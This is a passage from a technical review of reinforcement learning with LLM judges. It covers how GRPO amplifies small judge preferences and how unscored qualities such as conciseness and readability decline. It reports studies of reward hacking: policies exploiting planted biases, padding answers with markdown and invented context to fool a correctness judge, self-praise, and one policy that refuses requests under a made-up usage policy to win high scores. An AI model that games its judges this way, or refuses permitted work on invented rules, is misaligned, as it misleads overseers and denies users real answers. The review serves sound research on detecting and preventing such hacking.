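At λ = 0.5, the unscored quality falls by more than a third, but the sum falls by only 5 percent. At λ = 0.9, the sum falls by 23 percent. As λ approaches 1, the unscored quality approaches zero, the outcome in Theorem 1.

Wang and Huang suggest calculating the index before deployment to predict which qualities will suffer. The index ranks qualities correctly when they have equal true weights and similar returns to effort. Because the qualities share a budget, only the comparison between their indices matters, so a scored quality with an index below 1 can get more effort than in the ideal, contrary to Wang and Huang's claim. If r is 0.9 instead of 1 in the case above, with λ = 0.5, the scored quality has an index of 0.95 and gets 78 percent of the effort,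 compared with 50 percent in the ideal.

Proposition 1 also uses a different baseline from a developer's. It compares the trained policy with an ideal policy, while a developer wants to know whether training made the model worse. Suppose the starting model put only 0.15 units of effort into each quality and left the rest of the budget unused. If training at λ = 0.5 brought the whole budget into use, the unscored quality would rise from 0.15 units to 0.20. That would be an improvement, but it would still count as "under-investment" in Wang and Huang's sense because the ideal is 0.50.

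### What the KL penalty preserves

None of these models includes a starting policy that training has to stay close to. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an optimizer that must leave unchanged every attribute the proxy leaves out. Under this restriction, if the proxy is suitable, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. A KL penalty is a looser restriction of this kind, because it penalizes every departure from the starting model, whichever quality it affects.

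The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty has a short proof, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. For a fixed prompt, take the expected reward minus the penalty and set its derivative for each π(y) to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities adding up to 1. This gives

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + constant

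so training multiplies the starting probability of each output by a factor proportional to exp(r(y)/β), which depends only on its reward. With a correct-or-incorrect reward, every correct answer to a prompt gets the same factor. Correct answers as a group become more common, but the share of them that is readable stays exactly as it was.

Overall readability can still change, because the mix of correct and incorrect answers changes. Suppose that half of a model's answers to a prompt are correct, and that 60 percent of the correct answers and 80 percent of the incorrect ones are readable. Before training, readability is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 80 = 70 percent. Now choose β so that 90 percent of answers become correct. Each correct answer then needs a factor nine times that of an incorrect one, so exp(1/β) = 9 and β ≈ 0.455. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gets the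 same β for a move from 50 to 90 percent. Readability after training is

0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 80 = 62 percent

so it falls by 8 points, although no answer lost any reward for being readable. If the two percentages are the other way round, with 80 percent of correct answers readable and 60 percent of incorrect ones, readability rises from 70 to 78 percent. If they are equal, it doesn't change. In general,

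change in readability = (m − a) × (p₁ − p₀)

where a and m are the shares of correct answers before and after training, and p₁ and p₀ are the readable shares among correct and incorrect answers. This argument is a derivation from the standard formula with made-up percentages, not a published finding.

It also limits the fall. However small β becomes, readability in the first case can't drop below 60 percent, the level among the starting model's correct answers. Dymetman calls the limiting policy the filtered model, which is the starting model with its incorrect outputs removed and the rest kept in their original proportions. Under Theorem 1, by contrast, the unmentioned quality falls to the lowest possible level.

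For rewards with more than two values, such as a weighted rubric score, the same reasoning gives

change in average q = Cov(q, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

where q is any measure of the excluded quality, and the covariance and expectation are over the starting model's outputs for one prompt. The restriction to one prompt matters. Hard questions may produce both more errors and worse prose, so that correctness and readability go together in the pooled data. If they are unrelated among the answers to each single question, the formula still predicts no change.

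### When training misses the KL optimum

The penalty protects the excluded quality only if training gets near this optimum, and some training leaves the penalty out. Dymetman shows that with a correct-or-incorrect reward and no penalty, every policy that always answers correctly gets the same score. A policy that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as the filtered model. Readable and unreadable correct answers also score the same, so which kind the model ends up producing depends on the path training happens to take.

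A small penalty can fail too, because a real model can't represent every distribution. Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence counts as correct if its first and last tokens match, which makes 9 of the 27 sequences correct. The policy picks each token based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first token when it picks the last. The trained policy put 97 percent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token three times at β = 0.2, and on just one of those sequences at β = 0.1. The filtered model would have given about 49 percent to the six correct sequences that contain two different tokens.

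The check in this experiment didn't score repetition, but repetition came to dominate because repeating the last token was the easiest way for such a simple policy to be correct. A large language model has a much better memory, and Dymetman presents the extension to real training as a qualitative prediction. If it holds, an excluded quality could move sharply towards the level found in the easiest high-scoring answers. Those might be bare names for a short factual question, or paragraphs from a template for an essay.

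*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces such collapse to the goal of maximizing expected reward. On its account, a KL penalty only counteracts that pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully.

### Assumptions that decide the outcome

The resource models and the KL formula differ most clearly in their predictions for answers the judge marks correct. Under the KL formula, the readable share of correct answers to a given prompt stays fixed, and all change comes from the mix of correct and incorrect answers. If the policy instead shifts effort from prose to correctness, its correct answers should become less readable too. A held-out judge can therefore distinguish the two explanations by scoring readability separately for correct and incorrect answers, before and after training. In the first worked case, the change in mix fully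 explains a drop to 62 percent, so a drop to 50 percent would leave 12 points unexplained.

A shared budget is plausible only for some tasks. Developers can test whether output length is one by training the same model with different length limits. In Wang and Huang's model, a larger budget raises the effort on every quality, so looser limits should restore some readability. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, looser limits shouldn't restore any, because all the extra room goes to the scored qualities. If readability doesn't depend on the limit, the qualities probably don't compete for output length, though they might compete for something else, such as the model's limited capacity. Wang and Huang also predict that an agent built from the same starting model will lose more on its unscored qualities when it has more tools, because each pair of tools creates new ways for the work to go wrong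 that the evaluation doesn't cover.

A length penalty can make an excluded quality fall even at the exact KL optimum. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer minus 0.001 per token. A bare 50-token correct answer then earns 0.1 more than a 150-token correct answer with an explanation. The formula lowers the odds of the longer answer relative to the shorter one by 20 percent at β = 0.455 and by 86 percent at β = 0.05. The penalty causes this fall even though the judge follows its exclusion clause. The penalty has the opposite effect on excluded qualities that shorten answers, such as concision. A training run without the length penalty would show how much of the change the penalty causes.

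Correlation is the easiest of these conditions to check because checking it requires no training. A developer can sample many answers per prompt from the starting model, score them for correctness and the excluded quality, and put the scores into the formula to forecast the sign and size of the change in that quality. Wang and Huang accept that effort on a scored quality can also improve a related unscored one, for instance when more reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They argue that some under-investment remains as long as the relation is imperfect, but under-investment here again means a shortfall from the ideal.

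The forecast is less reliable when training strongly optimizes a graded score. Neth points out that a correlation can vanish once something optimizes for one of the correlated variables. Answers that meet nearly every criterion may be so rare in the starting samples that the correlation among ordinary answers gives little information about them. Measuring the correlation again among the highest-scoring samples, and during training, would show whether it still holds.

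Both kinds of theory describe an end point, and real training stops before reaching it. Neth stresses that Theorem 1 contains no information about speed, so a quality that has fallen only slightly after a few hundred steps is not evidence against it. A better test is to continue training after accuracy has levelled off. With a correct-or-incorrect reward and a fixed β, the KL formula predicts that readability will level off too.

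Chance can also shift an unscored quality, especially in a short run. If three of the eight answers in a GRPO group are correct and all three happen to be lower-case fragments, the update reinforces lower-case fragments along with the right answer. If case is unrelated to correctness, these accidents should roughly cancel out over many groups, but they may still leave a noticeable drift in a single run. Repeating the run with different random seeds distinguishes this drift from the effects of competition or correlation. A quality that is only drifting should end higher in some runs and lower in others, whereas competition or correlation should push it the same way in most runs.

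## What training does with a judge that only partly obeys

Few of the judges tested so far completely ignore a quality that the rubric excludes. The remaining preference may change a score by only a few hundredths of a point. That would hardly matter in a benchmark, but it can have a large effect when the score is used as a training reward, because GRPO compares each output only with others for the same prompt and then rescales the differences.

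### How GRPO enlarges a small preference

Here is an illustration with invented scores. A policy samples eight outputs for one prompt, all equally correct. Four use markdown and four are plain prose. The rubric tells the judge to ignore formatting, but the judge still gives 1.05 to the markdown answers and 1.00 to the plain ones. The mean is 1.025 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so the advantages are

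- markdown: (1.05 − 1.025) / 0.025 = +1
- plain prose: (1.00 − 1.025) / 0.025 = −1

Now suppose four outputs are correct and score 1, while the other four are wrong and score 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. So the update pushes the policy towards markdown in the first group as hard as it pushes towards correct answers in the second.

The size of the judge's preference has almost no effect on the advantages. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that multiplying all the rewards in a group by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. If one output in eight scores higher than the rest, by any amount, it gets about +2.5 and the others get about −0.35. The exception is when the gap is so small that the constant implementations add to the standard deviation, to avoid dividing by zero, starts to matter.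 With a constant of 0.0001, the gap between markdown and prose would have to shrink from 0.05 to 0.0002 before the advantages fell by half.

Differences in correctness weaken the preference for markdown. If half of the markdown answers and half of the plain ones are wrong, the scores are 1.05, 1.00, 0.05 and 0.00, and the advantages are about +1.05, +0.95, −0.95 and −1.05. Markdown then raises an answer's advantage by about 0.1, while correctness raises it by about 2. The preference reaches full strength only when all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong. Such groups provide no signal with an obedient judge, but with a partly obedient one they reward style alone, and successful training produces more and more of them.

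Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies random noise as much as it magnifies bias. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing this division improved both quality and diversity when rewards were finely graded and noisy. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that updates become noisier as the variance of rewards within a prompt shrinks, and *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that an inconsistent judge can flip the sign of an advantage. Unlike a bias, which pushes the same way every time, noise partly averages out over many groups.

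*What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") drops the division by the group's standard deviation and uses the reward minus the group mean. In the illustration, the advantages shrink to ±0.025, compared with ±0.5 when correctness differs. Batch scaling instead divides by the standard deviation across the whole batch of prompts. If that is 0.5, the advantages are ±0.05. Both methods keep the preference at its original size relative to correctness, but neither removes it. Yue and Vance (2026) had to drop the division in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* to study different rewards for answering "I don't know", because the size of that reward would otherwise have made no difference within a group.

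GRPO also gives hard questions extra weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives that, for pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, GRPO weights an improvement in the pass rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). An improvement from 5 percent therefore counts about 2.3 times as much as an equal one from 50 percent. If headings get a few wrong answers accepted, the reward for headings is strongest on the questions the policy is least able to answer.

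### Biases planted in a judge

Real judges have many preferences at once, so it is hard to trace a change in the policy to any one of them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gets around this with a training environment called CHERRL, which adds a known bias to the reward:

J_biased = J_unbiased + α · b

J_unbiased is the score from an ordinary rubric-based judge, between 0 and 1. A second judge sets b to 1 if it finds one chosen feature in the response and to 0 otherwise. The first judge's rubric has no instruction to ignore the feature, so these are cases of omission, but an artificial bonus replaces the judge's own preference. The bonus α is 0.5 in the main experiments, ten times the bonus in the markdown illustration.

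The four features were particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise of the response itself and a fixed three-part structure. Each run used one feature and trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on either instruction-following tasks or medical questions from HealthBench. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were warm closings on instruction tasks and the three-part structure on medical questions, perhaps because the policy rarely produced those features by chance.

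The paper dates the start of hacking to the step where the biased score had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

| Training tasks | Rewarded feature | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Warm closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part structure | 301 | 0.86 |
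| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps. The paper concludes that a policy discovers a bias sooner when the feature accompanies real success, because the same updates reinforce both. The six runs fit this fairly well, but the evidence is thinner than the paper suggests. When the paper repeated two of the runs with α at 0.3 and at 1, hacking started later in the run with the higher odds ratio both times. The self-praise runs show that a feature can become dominant even if it is initially more common in unsuccessful answers.

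The size of the bonus mattered less than one might expect. Cutting α from 1 to 0.3 delayed the start from step 70 to 133 for particular words on medical questions, and from step 262 to 316 for the three-part structure. GRPO's rescaling may be part of the reason, but the paper did not compare variants of the algorithm. It also did not try bonuses as small as a few hundredths of a point.

As the rewarded features became more common, task performance suffered. Qwen3-4B started at 42.8 on HealthBench. Training on the clean score raised it to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The other five hacked models also did worse on their own type of task than models trained without the bonus.

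A developer who saw only the biased score would see steady progress. The paper therefore tested whether detectors could find the hacking from training logs that contained the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but did not show how much of each total was bonus. Its own detector is an agent that compares early and late responses and tests hypotheses about what changed. It found all six cases, and its dates were off by 20 steps on average. General-purpose coding agents also found all six but dated them less accurately. Two simpler monitors, which looked at sampled responses one at a time, missed three. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison does not measure false alarms.

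### A correctness judge that rewarded formatting

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes a case that arose by accident with the SimpleQA grading prompt. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, designed SimpleQA so that every question has a single indisputable answer, which should make grading easy. The prompt's exclusion clause (reproduced by the software company Braintrust) doesn't list markdown, so formatting falls only under the general rule that nothing but meaning matters. This is still exclusion by instruction, but less explicit than "ignore formatting".

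Su trained four models on four mixtures of rewards, in 16 runs. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer. Nothing unusual happened for about 400 steps. Then the share of SimpleQA responses that GPT-4o judged correct rose from about 5 percent to about 95 percent within a few hundred steps, although the training data contained no SimpleQA questions.

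The model had not learned the answers. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3 percent of the responses correct, but only 6.7 percent of all responses contained the reference answer, compared with 8 percent for the starting model. About 85 percent of the responses GPT-4o accepted did not contain the reference answer. The post's summary gives 6.7 percent as the share among accepted responses, which conflicts with its own table. The post does not explain why the 31.3 percent is so far below the 95 percent on the training curve.

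The presentation had changed. On HotpotQA, 59 percent of the model's responses had markdown headings, compared with at most 22 percent in any other run, and 55 percent had a made-up "Key context" section. To test whether presentation was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullets to the starting model's responses without changing the answers, and graded them again. Their score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3 to 17.3 percent.

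GPT-4o therefore probably had a large residual sensitivity to formatting before training began. The test does not fully isolate formatting, because a stronger model might slip in a correct answer while rewriting, and Su does not report how many rewritten responses contained the reference. The invented context also changes content as well as style. Still, a sensitivity this large gives GRPO many chances to reinforce formatting. When all eight responses to a hard question are wrong and GPT-4o accepts one because of its headings, that response gets the same +2.5 advantage as any sole accepted response in a group of eight.

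Only one of 16 runs went this way, so even a judge's strong preference does not guarantee inflation. Su later switched to a five-line prompt that asks only whether the response and the reference are equivalent, and has seen no such hacking in many runs since. Without a side-by-side comparison, it is hard to know how much the new prompt contributed.

### What carries over to new questions

The jump on SimpleQA shows a habit spreading beyond the training questions. Yue and Vance studied what spreads in 814 training runs, in which they taught two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or admit ignorance. An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" scored 0.5. The judges' prompt covered only correctness, so it omitted length and wording.

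What a model learned from verdicts on single answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. On training questions, the judge used in training accepted the model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points. The model had memorised particular wrong answers, which did not help on other questions.

The form of an answer did carry over to new questions. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted wrong answers 80 percent of the time if they were five words or longer. In 8 of 8 runs, the trained models also gave long answers to new questions, with an effect about two thirds as large as on the training questions. A model can apply a form to any question, unlike a memorised answer. Markdown, length and tone are also matters of form, so if a judge still favours them after being told to ignore them, a policy can learn them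 and use them on new questions.

Training with a judge that only partly obeys an exclusion clause can be useful. After training on the verdicts of a judge from the OLMo family, Llama 3.1 8B began to answer one set of questions in full sentences, and its answers became about twice as long. It correctly answered about a third of the questions it had previously got wrong, compared with 12 percent when it trained on the answer key.

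A preference about a kind of question also spreads, and very few verdicts are enough to teach it. The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama answered correctly before training. Yue and Vance set the grader's verdicts on those 12 by hand and changed nothing else. On new questions about former-state capitals it had known, the trained model refused to answer 5 percent when the grader had accepted all 12 and 90 percent when the grader had rejected them all. Its overall rate of "I don't know" was 6 to 8 percent in both cases, so the loss would not have shown up in that figure.

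Trained models also exaggerated their judges' preferences. At its strictest setting, the OLMo judge rejected 84 percent of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46 percent of those about present-day ones. The Llama model it trained refused to answer 89 percent of questions about former states and 5 percent of those about present-day ones. If formatting behaves the same way, a judge that slightly prefers markdown could produce a model that uses it nearly everywhere. These experiments covered only short answers, and most used a KL penalty. In one run without the penalty, the model answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

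### Judges that reason before scoring

A better judge should be harder to exploit. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics with judges that had no reference answer. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, acceptance of the smallest policy's answers rose from 68 to 100 percent while its accuracy fell from 33 to 9 percent. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 47 to 58 percent and accuracy stayed at 33 percent. The accepted wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions containing a mistake, so a policy can exploit a judge without using extra formatting.

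A stronger judge is only a limited defence. Zhou (2026) found in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55 percent of the errors a policy had learned to produce.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that write out their reasoning with judges that give a score immediately. The judges were Qwen3 models fine-tuned to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which also served as the held-out judge. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges came to earn nearly the maximum reward, but their held-out scores rose and then fell. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the fall, and neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b prevented it.

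With reasoning judges, held-out scores kept rising. But when Liu and colleagues read roughly 100 outputs from one of the best-scoring policies, a Llama model, they found the same trick throughout. The model refused the request, made up a usage policy that forbade it, and added a note that the refusal was correct. With GPT-4.1 as judge, it scored 89.6 percent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent.

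The judges' prompt already included a rule against outputs designed to win high scores. Liu and colleagues then added rules aimed at this exact pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to catch it. A clause that only told the judge to ignore self-praise would probably do no better against this policy.

Accuracy on a fixed test also failed to predict how training would turn out. A non-reasoning judge with rubrics agreed with gpt-oss-120b about as well as the best reasoning judge did (0.897 and 0.893, where 1 is perfect agreement), but held-out scores fell for policies trained with the non-reasoning judge and rose for those trained with the reasoning judge. Paired tests of residual sensitivity may have the same weakness, because they use ordinary answers and a policy in training can find unusual ones.

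### Which way the excluded quality moves

When a judge only partly obeys an exclusion clause, training pushes the policy towards what the judge still prefers. GPT-4o favoured headings, so Su's model produced more of them, even though the clause was meant to keep formatting out of the reward. A judge that still deducts points for slang, as both judges did in the essay test by Jadhav and colleagues, would instead push a policy towards formal prose, preserving a quality that many readers want despite the clause.

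Adding more of a feature doesn't always improve the quality it is meant to serve. Headings can help readers through a long explanation but only clutter a two-word answer, and a judge that generally favors markdown may reward both. A held-out judge with the same preference would then report an improvement, which may be why some of CHERRL's hacked models lost little on Arena-Hard. Counting headings, words and self-praising sentences avoids this problem because the counts don't depend on a judge's preferences.

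Such counts can also help identify the cause. At the KL optimum, training with a judge that fully obeys the exclusion clause leaves the share of markdown among correct answers to a prompt unchanged. A rise in that share across several runs therefore suggests that the judge still responds to markdown, provided that no other part of the reward favours it. Retraining without GRPO's division by the standard deviation would then show how much of the rise comes from that rescaling.

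## Text: what happens to qualities the reward leaves out

No published experiment seems to have trained the same policy both with and without an exclusion clause in the judge's rubric, so nobody knows how much the clause itself changes a trained model's writing. The clearest case of exclusion by instruction in text is Su's SimpleQA run, where headings became more common because the judge rewarded them despite the clause.

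Most of the other evidence comes from rubrics that omit a quality. Some comes from graders that never see the quality, and these graders can stand in for a judge that fully follows its exclusion clause.

### Medical answers that cover more and read worse

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the most detailed study of omission in text. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own weighted rubric from the public collection RubricHub. They trained on each set once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three held-out judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, evaluated the results. The strong judge agreed with the majority of these three on 92 percent of criteria. The weak judge agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science.

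The researchers first measured how far each policy exploited its judge's mistakes. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three held-out judges rejected. With the weak judge, this exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. The mistakes were split about evenly among accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, giving credit for something the answer only implied, and accepting a related point in place of the exact one.

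They also devised a check, the self-internalization gap, that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the check compares the probability the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. If the gap narrows, the policy has come to write as though the rubric were in its prompt. Within each run, the narrowing correlated with the panel's rubric scores at 0.91 to 0.97, so it can help developers decide when to stop training. But the gap and the panel's scores both depend on the rubric's criteria, so neither can detect a loss in a quality the rubric omits.

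To look for such losses, they compared the starting model's answers to 500 medical prompts with those of the policy trained by the strong judge. The held-out judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent when they did not. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column gives the changes on HealthBench prompts, which were not used in training.

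| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

To see what the reward had encouraged, Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Presence criteria, which reward including something such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, hold 90.2 percent of the weight. Absence criteria, which penalize errors or forbid something, hold 8.6 percent. Over training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.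 The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The rubrics omit, or nearly omit, conciseness and relevance. Criteria about style and communication make up 11.3 percent of the weight, and a few may concern brevity, but the rubrics mostly reward adding material.

Factual correctness is different because the rubrics do score it. However, criteria for it, such as requiring that an answer contain no medically incorrect statements, account for only 3.6 percent of the weight. The trained policy met these criteria slightly more often than the starting model (39.1 percent against 36.2 percent), but its rating for factual correctness fell.

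Length may explain much of this discrepancy. Under the rating prompt, judges count false claims and give a 7 for none and a 1 for five or more. An answer that makes more claims can therefore lose points even if the same proportion of them are true. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt from different stages of training, the answers that met more presence criteria contained more false claims, but the proportion of their claims that were false was no higher.

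The same prompt also tells judges to score conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The judges without the rubric therefore had different priorities from the rubric's, and a patient who wants every possible cause listed might agree with the rubric. No people compared the two models' answers. Still, each of the three judges marked conciseness down by about three points out of seven, which seems a large drop to attribute to the prompt's wording.

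Overall quality fell less when the training judge was more accurate. GPT-5.4's ratings fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and by 1.65 and 0.31 in science. Training with the weak judge also produced longer answers, which in medicine reached 4.1 times their starting length, compared with 2.8 times with the strong judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues caution that the link between presence-heavy rubrics and the decline is only correlational. They did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics and ran each configuration with a single random seed. They link the smaller losses on HealthBench to its more balanced criteria, which put 76.1 percent of the weight on presence and 22.5 percent on absence. But the policy never trained on those criteria, and the ratings in the table didn't use them. The losses were more likely smaller because answers to the HealthBench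 prompts grew by a factor of only 1.7.

### Missing criteria or a bad sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal and tested several explanations for it. Training on medical rubrics raised a Qwen3-4B policy's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that doctors had written to check whether an answer gets the main decision right for the person asking. Given only the message "My baby has a fever," the policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which required that the answer not bury the referral in verbose text.

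Shortening the answers by 42 percent left the second score unchanged, so length alone was not the cause. Changing the judge didn't help either, but combining the same criteria differently, without rewording them, did. In the usual weighted sum, a policy can miss the key decision and recover the points with easy advice, such as a reminder to stay hydrated. Giving credit for a group of criteria only when the answer met all of them removed a third of the loss, and having the judge score the whole list at once removed nearly 40 percent.

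So part of the loss was in qualities that the rubric did score but that a policy could give up with only a small drop in reward. The paper also measured this incentive before any training, by editing the starting model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it.

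Omission may explain some of the rest. No criterion penalized a policy for burying the decision under other material, or for recommending a risky test that the patient didn't need. The medical case therefore mixes omission with poor weighting, and the experiments don't fully separate the two.

These runs had no KL penalty by default. Adding one restored the second score only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the policy from learning, so in this setting it could not preserve the gains in coverage while preventing the losses.

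The outcome also varied by subject. Two held-out judges compared trained and starting models without a rubric, and the table shows how often each preferred the starting model.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

For writing, the qualities the rubrics omitted either survived training or mattered less to the judges than the improvements did. In the science row, the two judges reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same answers, so that result depends on which judge is used.

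A quality can also fall when the rubric has criteria for it. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics for chat and sorted the criteria into five groups, including communication style. The total reward kept rising, but the style score stagnated. Criteria about conciseness made up a third of the style group's weight, and the score on them fell steadily. The policy had learned to meet more of the other criteria by listing irrelevant or redundant material.

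The judge scored conciseness throughout, so this was not exclusion of any kind. The result fits the model by Cross and colleagues, in which a badly chosen low weight can do nearly as much damage as no weight. It also weakens the case that omission made answers long-winded in the medical runs, since this might have happened even if every rubric had included a line about brevity. Overall quality still improved in the chat run, where the policy's Arena-Hard score rose from 61.8 to a peak of 70.8 and averaged 67.4 late in training.

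### A checker that never reads for content

The most extreme loss in text comes from instruction following. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, an existing dataset in which each prompt combines a request with formal constraints, such as a limit on how often any word may appear. A program gives a reward of 1 if the answer meets all the constraints and 1/256 if it doesn't. The program doesn't check whether the answer does what the user asked.

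This is a case of omission, and the scorer is a program rather than an LLM judge. Content has no effect on the program's scores, so the case shows what could happen if a judge perfectly followed an instruction to ignore content. Few designers would exclude so much on purpose.

The median length of answers to held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180, when the reward had reached its maximum, and to 18 by step 390. By then, 38 percent of all answers had fewer than 30 words and still earned a high reward. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of the Chinese revolution of 1911, with no word repeated more than four times, the policy answered "China" and received full marks.

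Content was left unscored and collapsed, but it also competed directly with the scored constraints, much as in the resource models. A real chapter will almost certainly break the rule against repeating a word too often, while a one-word answer can't. The result therefore gives little reason to expect a similar collapse in grammar.

Goldstein and colleagues also trained the same model on their own dataset, LIFT-Train, in which each task is to write a document. Programs check the formal constraints, and an LLM judge checks whether the text covers the required content. The median answer length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no answer under 30 words earned a high reward. In a separate test, the judge passed 45 of the 78 texts that human labelers had rejected, so even a lenient check on content seems to have been enough to prevent empty answers.

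Tasks that ask for whole documents lead to longer answers, which confounds the comparison. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also trained on a version without outlines, in which the constraints apply to the entire text, as they do in IFTrain. Answers did not collapse with that version either. The topics still differed, because IFTrain takes its requests from real chats and LIFT-Train builds its tasks from Wikipedia subjects.

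Benchmark scores barely reflected the damage. After 180 training steps on IFTrain, the policy's score on IFBench, which also uses programs to check constraints, had risen from 27.0 to 43.0 percent. Its scores on two broader tests of instruction following, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, had fallen by only 1.8 and 0.8 points. The policy may have been most prone to giving empty answers on prompts that resembled the training data.

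Some losses in instruction following have nothing to do with exclusion. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, the policy that had begun to claim compliance in its answers was tested on the same 541 prompts. It ended 133 answers with a summary or self-assessment, compared with 10 for the starting model, and failed 63 percent of the constraints on capitalization. A more forgiving test, which also tries each answer without its first line, last line or markdown emphasis, raised its accuracy by 12 points, so much of the failure came from what the policy had added around its answers. A rubric-based judge is meant to reward compliance, so this looks like a failure of judging.

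### Solutions that people struggled to check

The best evidence from human readers comes from an older paper, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), in which Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math. The model had first learned from derivations written by people, so its solutions started out fairly readable. During reinforcement learning, a program graded only whether the final answer was correct, so this is a case of withholding information, here the working, from the grader.

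Accuracy rose, but the solutions became longer as the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, they became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right. Kirchner and colleagues gave solutions from different stages of training to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct. The contractors were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training, especially for problems that the model could not reliably solve. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on earlier ones.

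In this experiment, the quality that fell is clearly the one the reward left out, and people measured the decline. The time limit does mix the effects of length and readability, because a long solution is hard to check in 45 seconds however well it reads. The experiment also does not show why the style changed. Solving a problem several ways may have helped the model reach the right answer, in which case the reward indirectly favoured the cluttered style.

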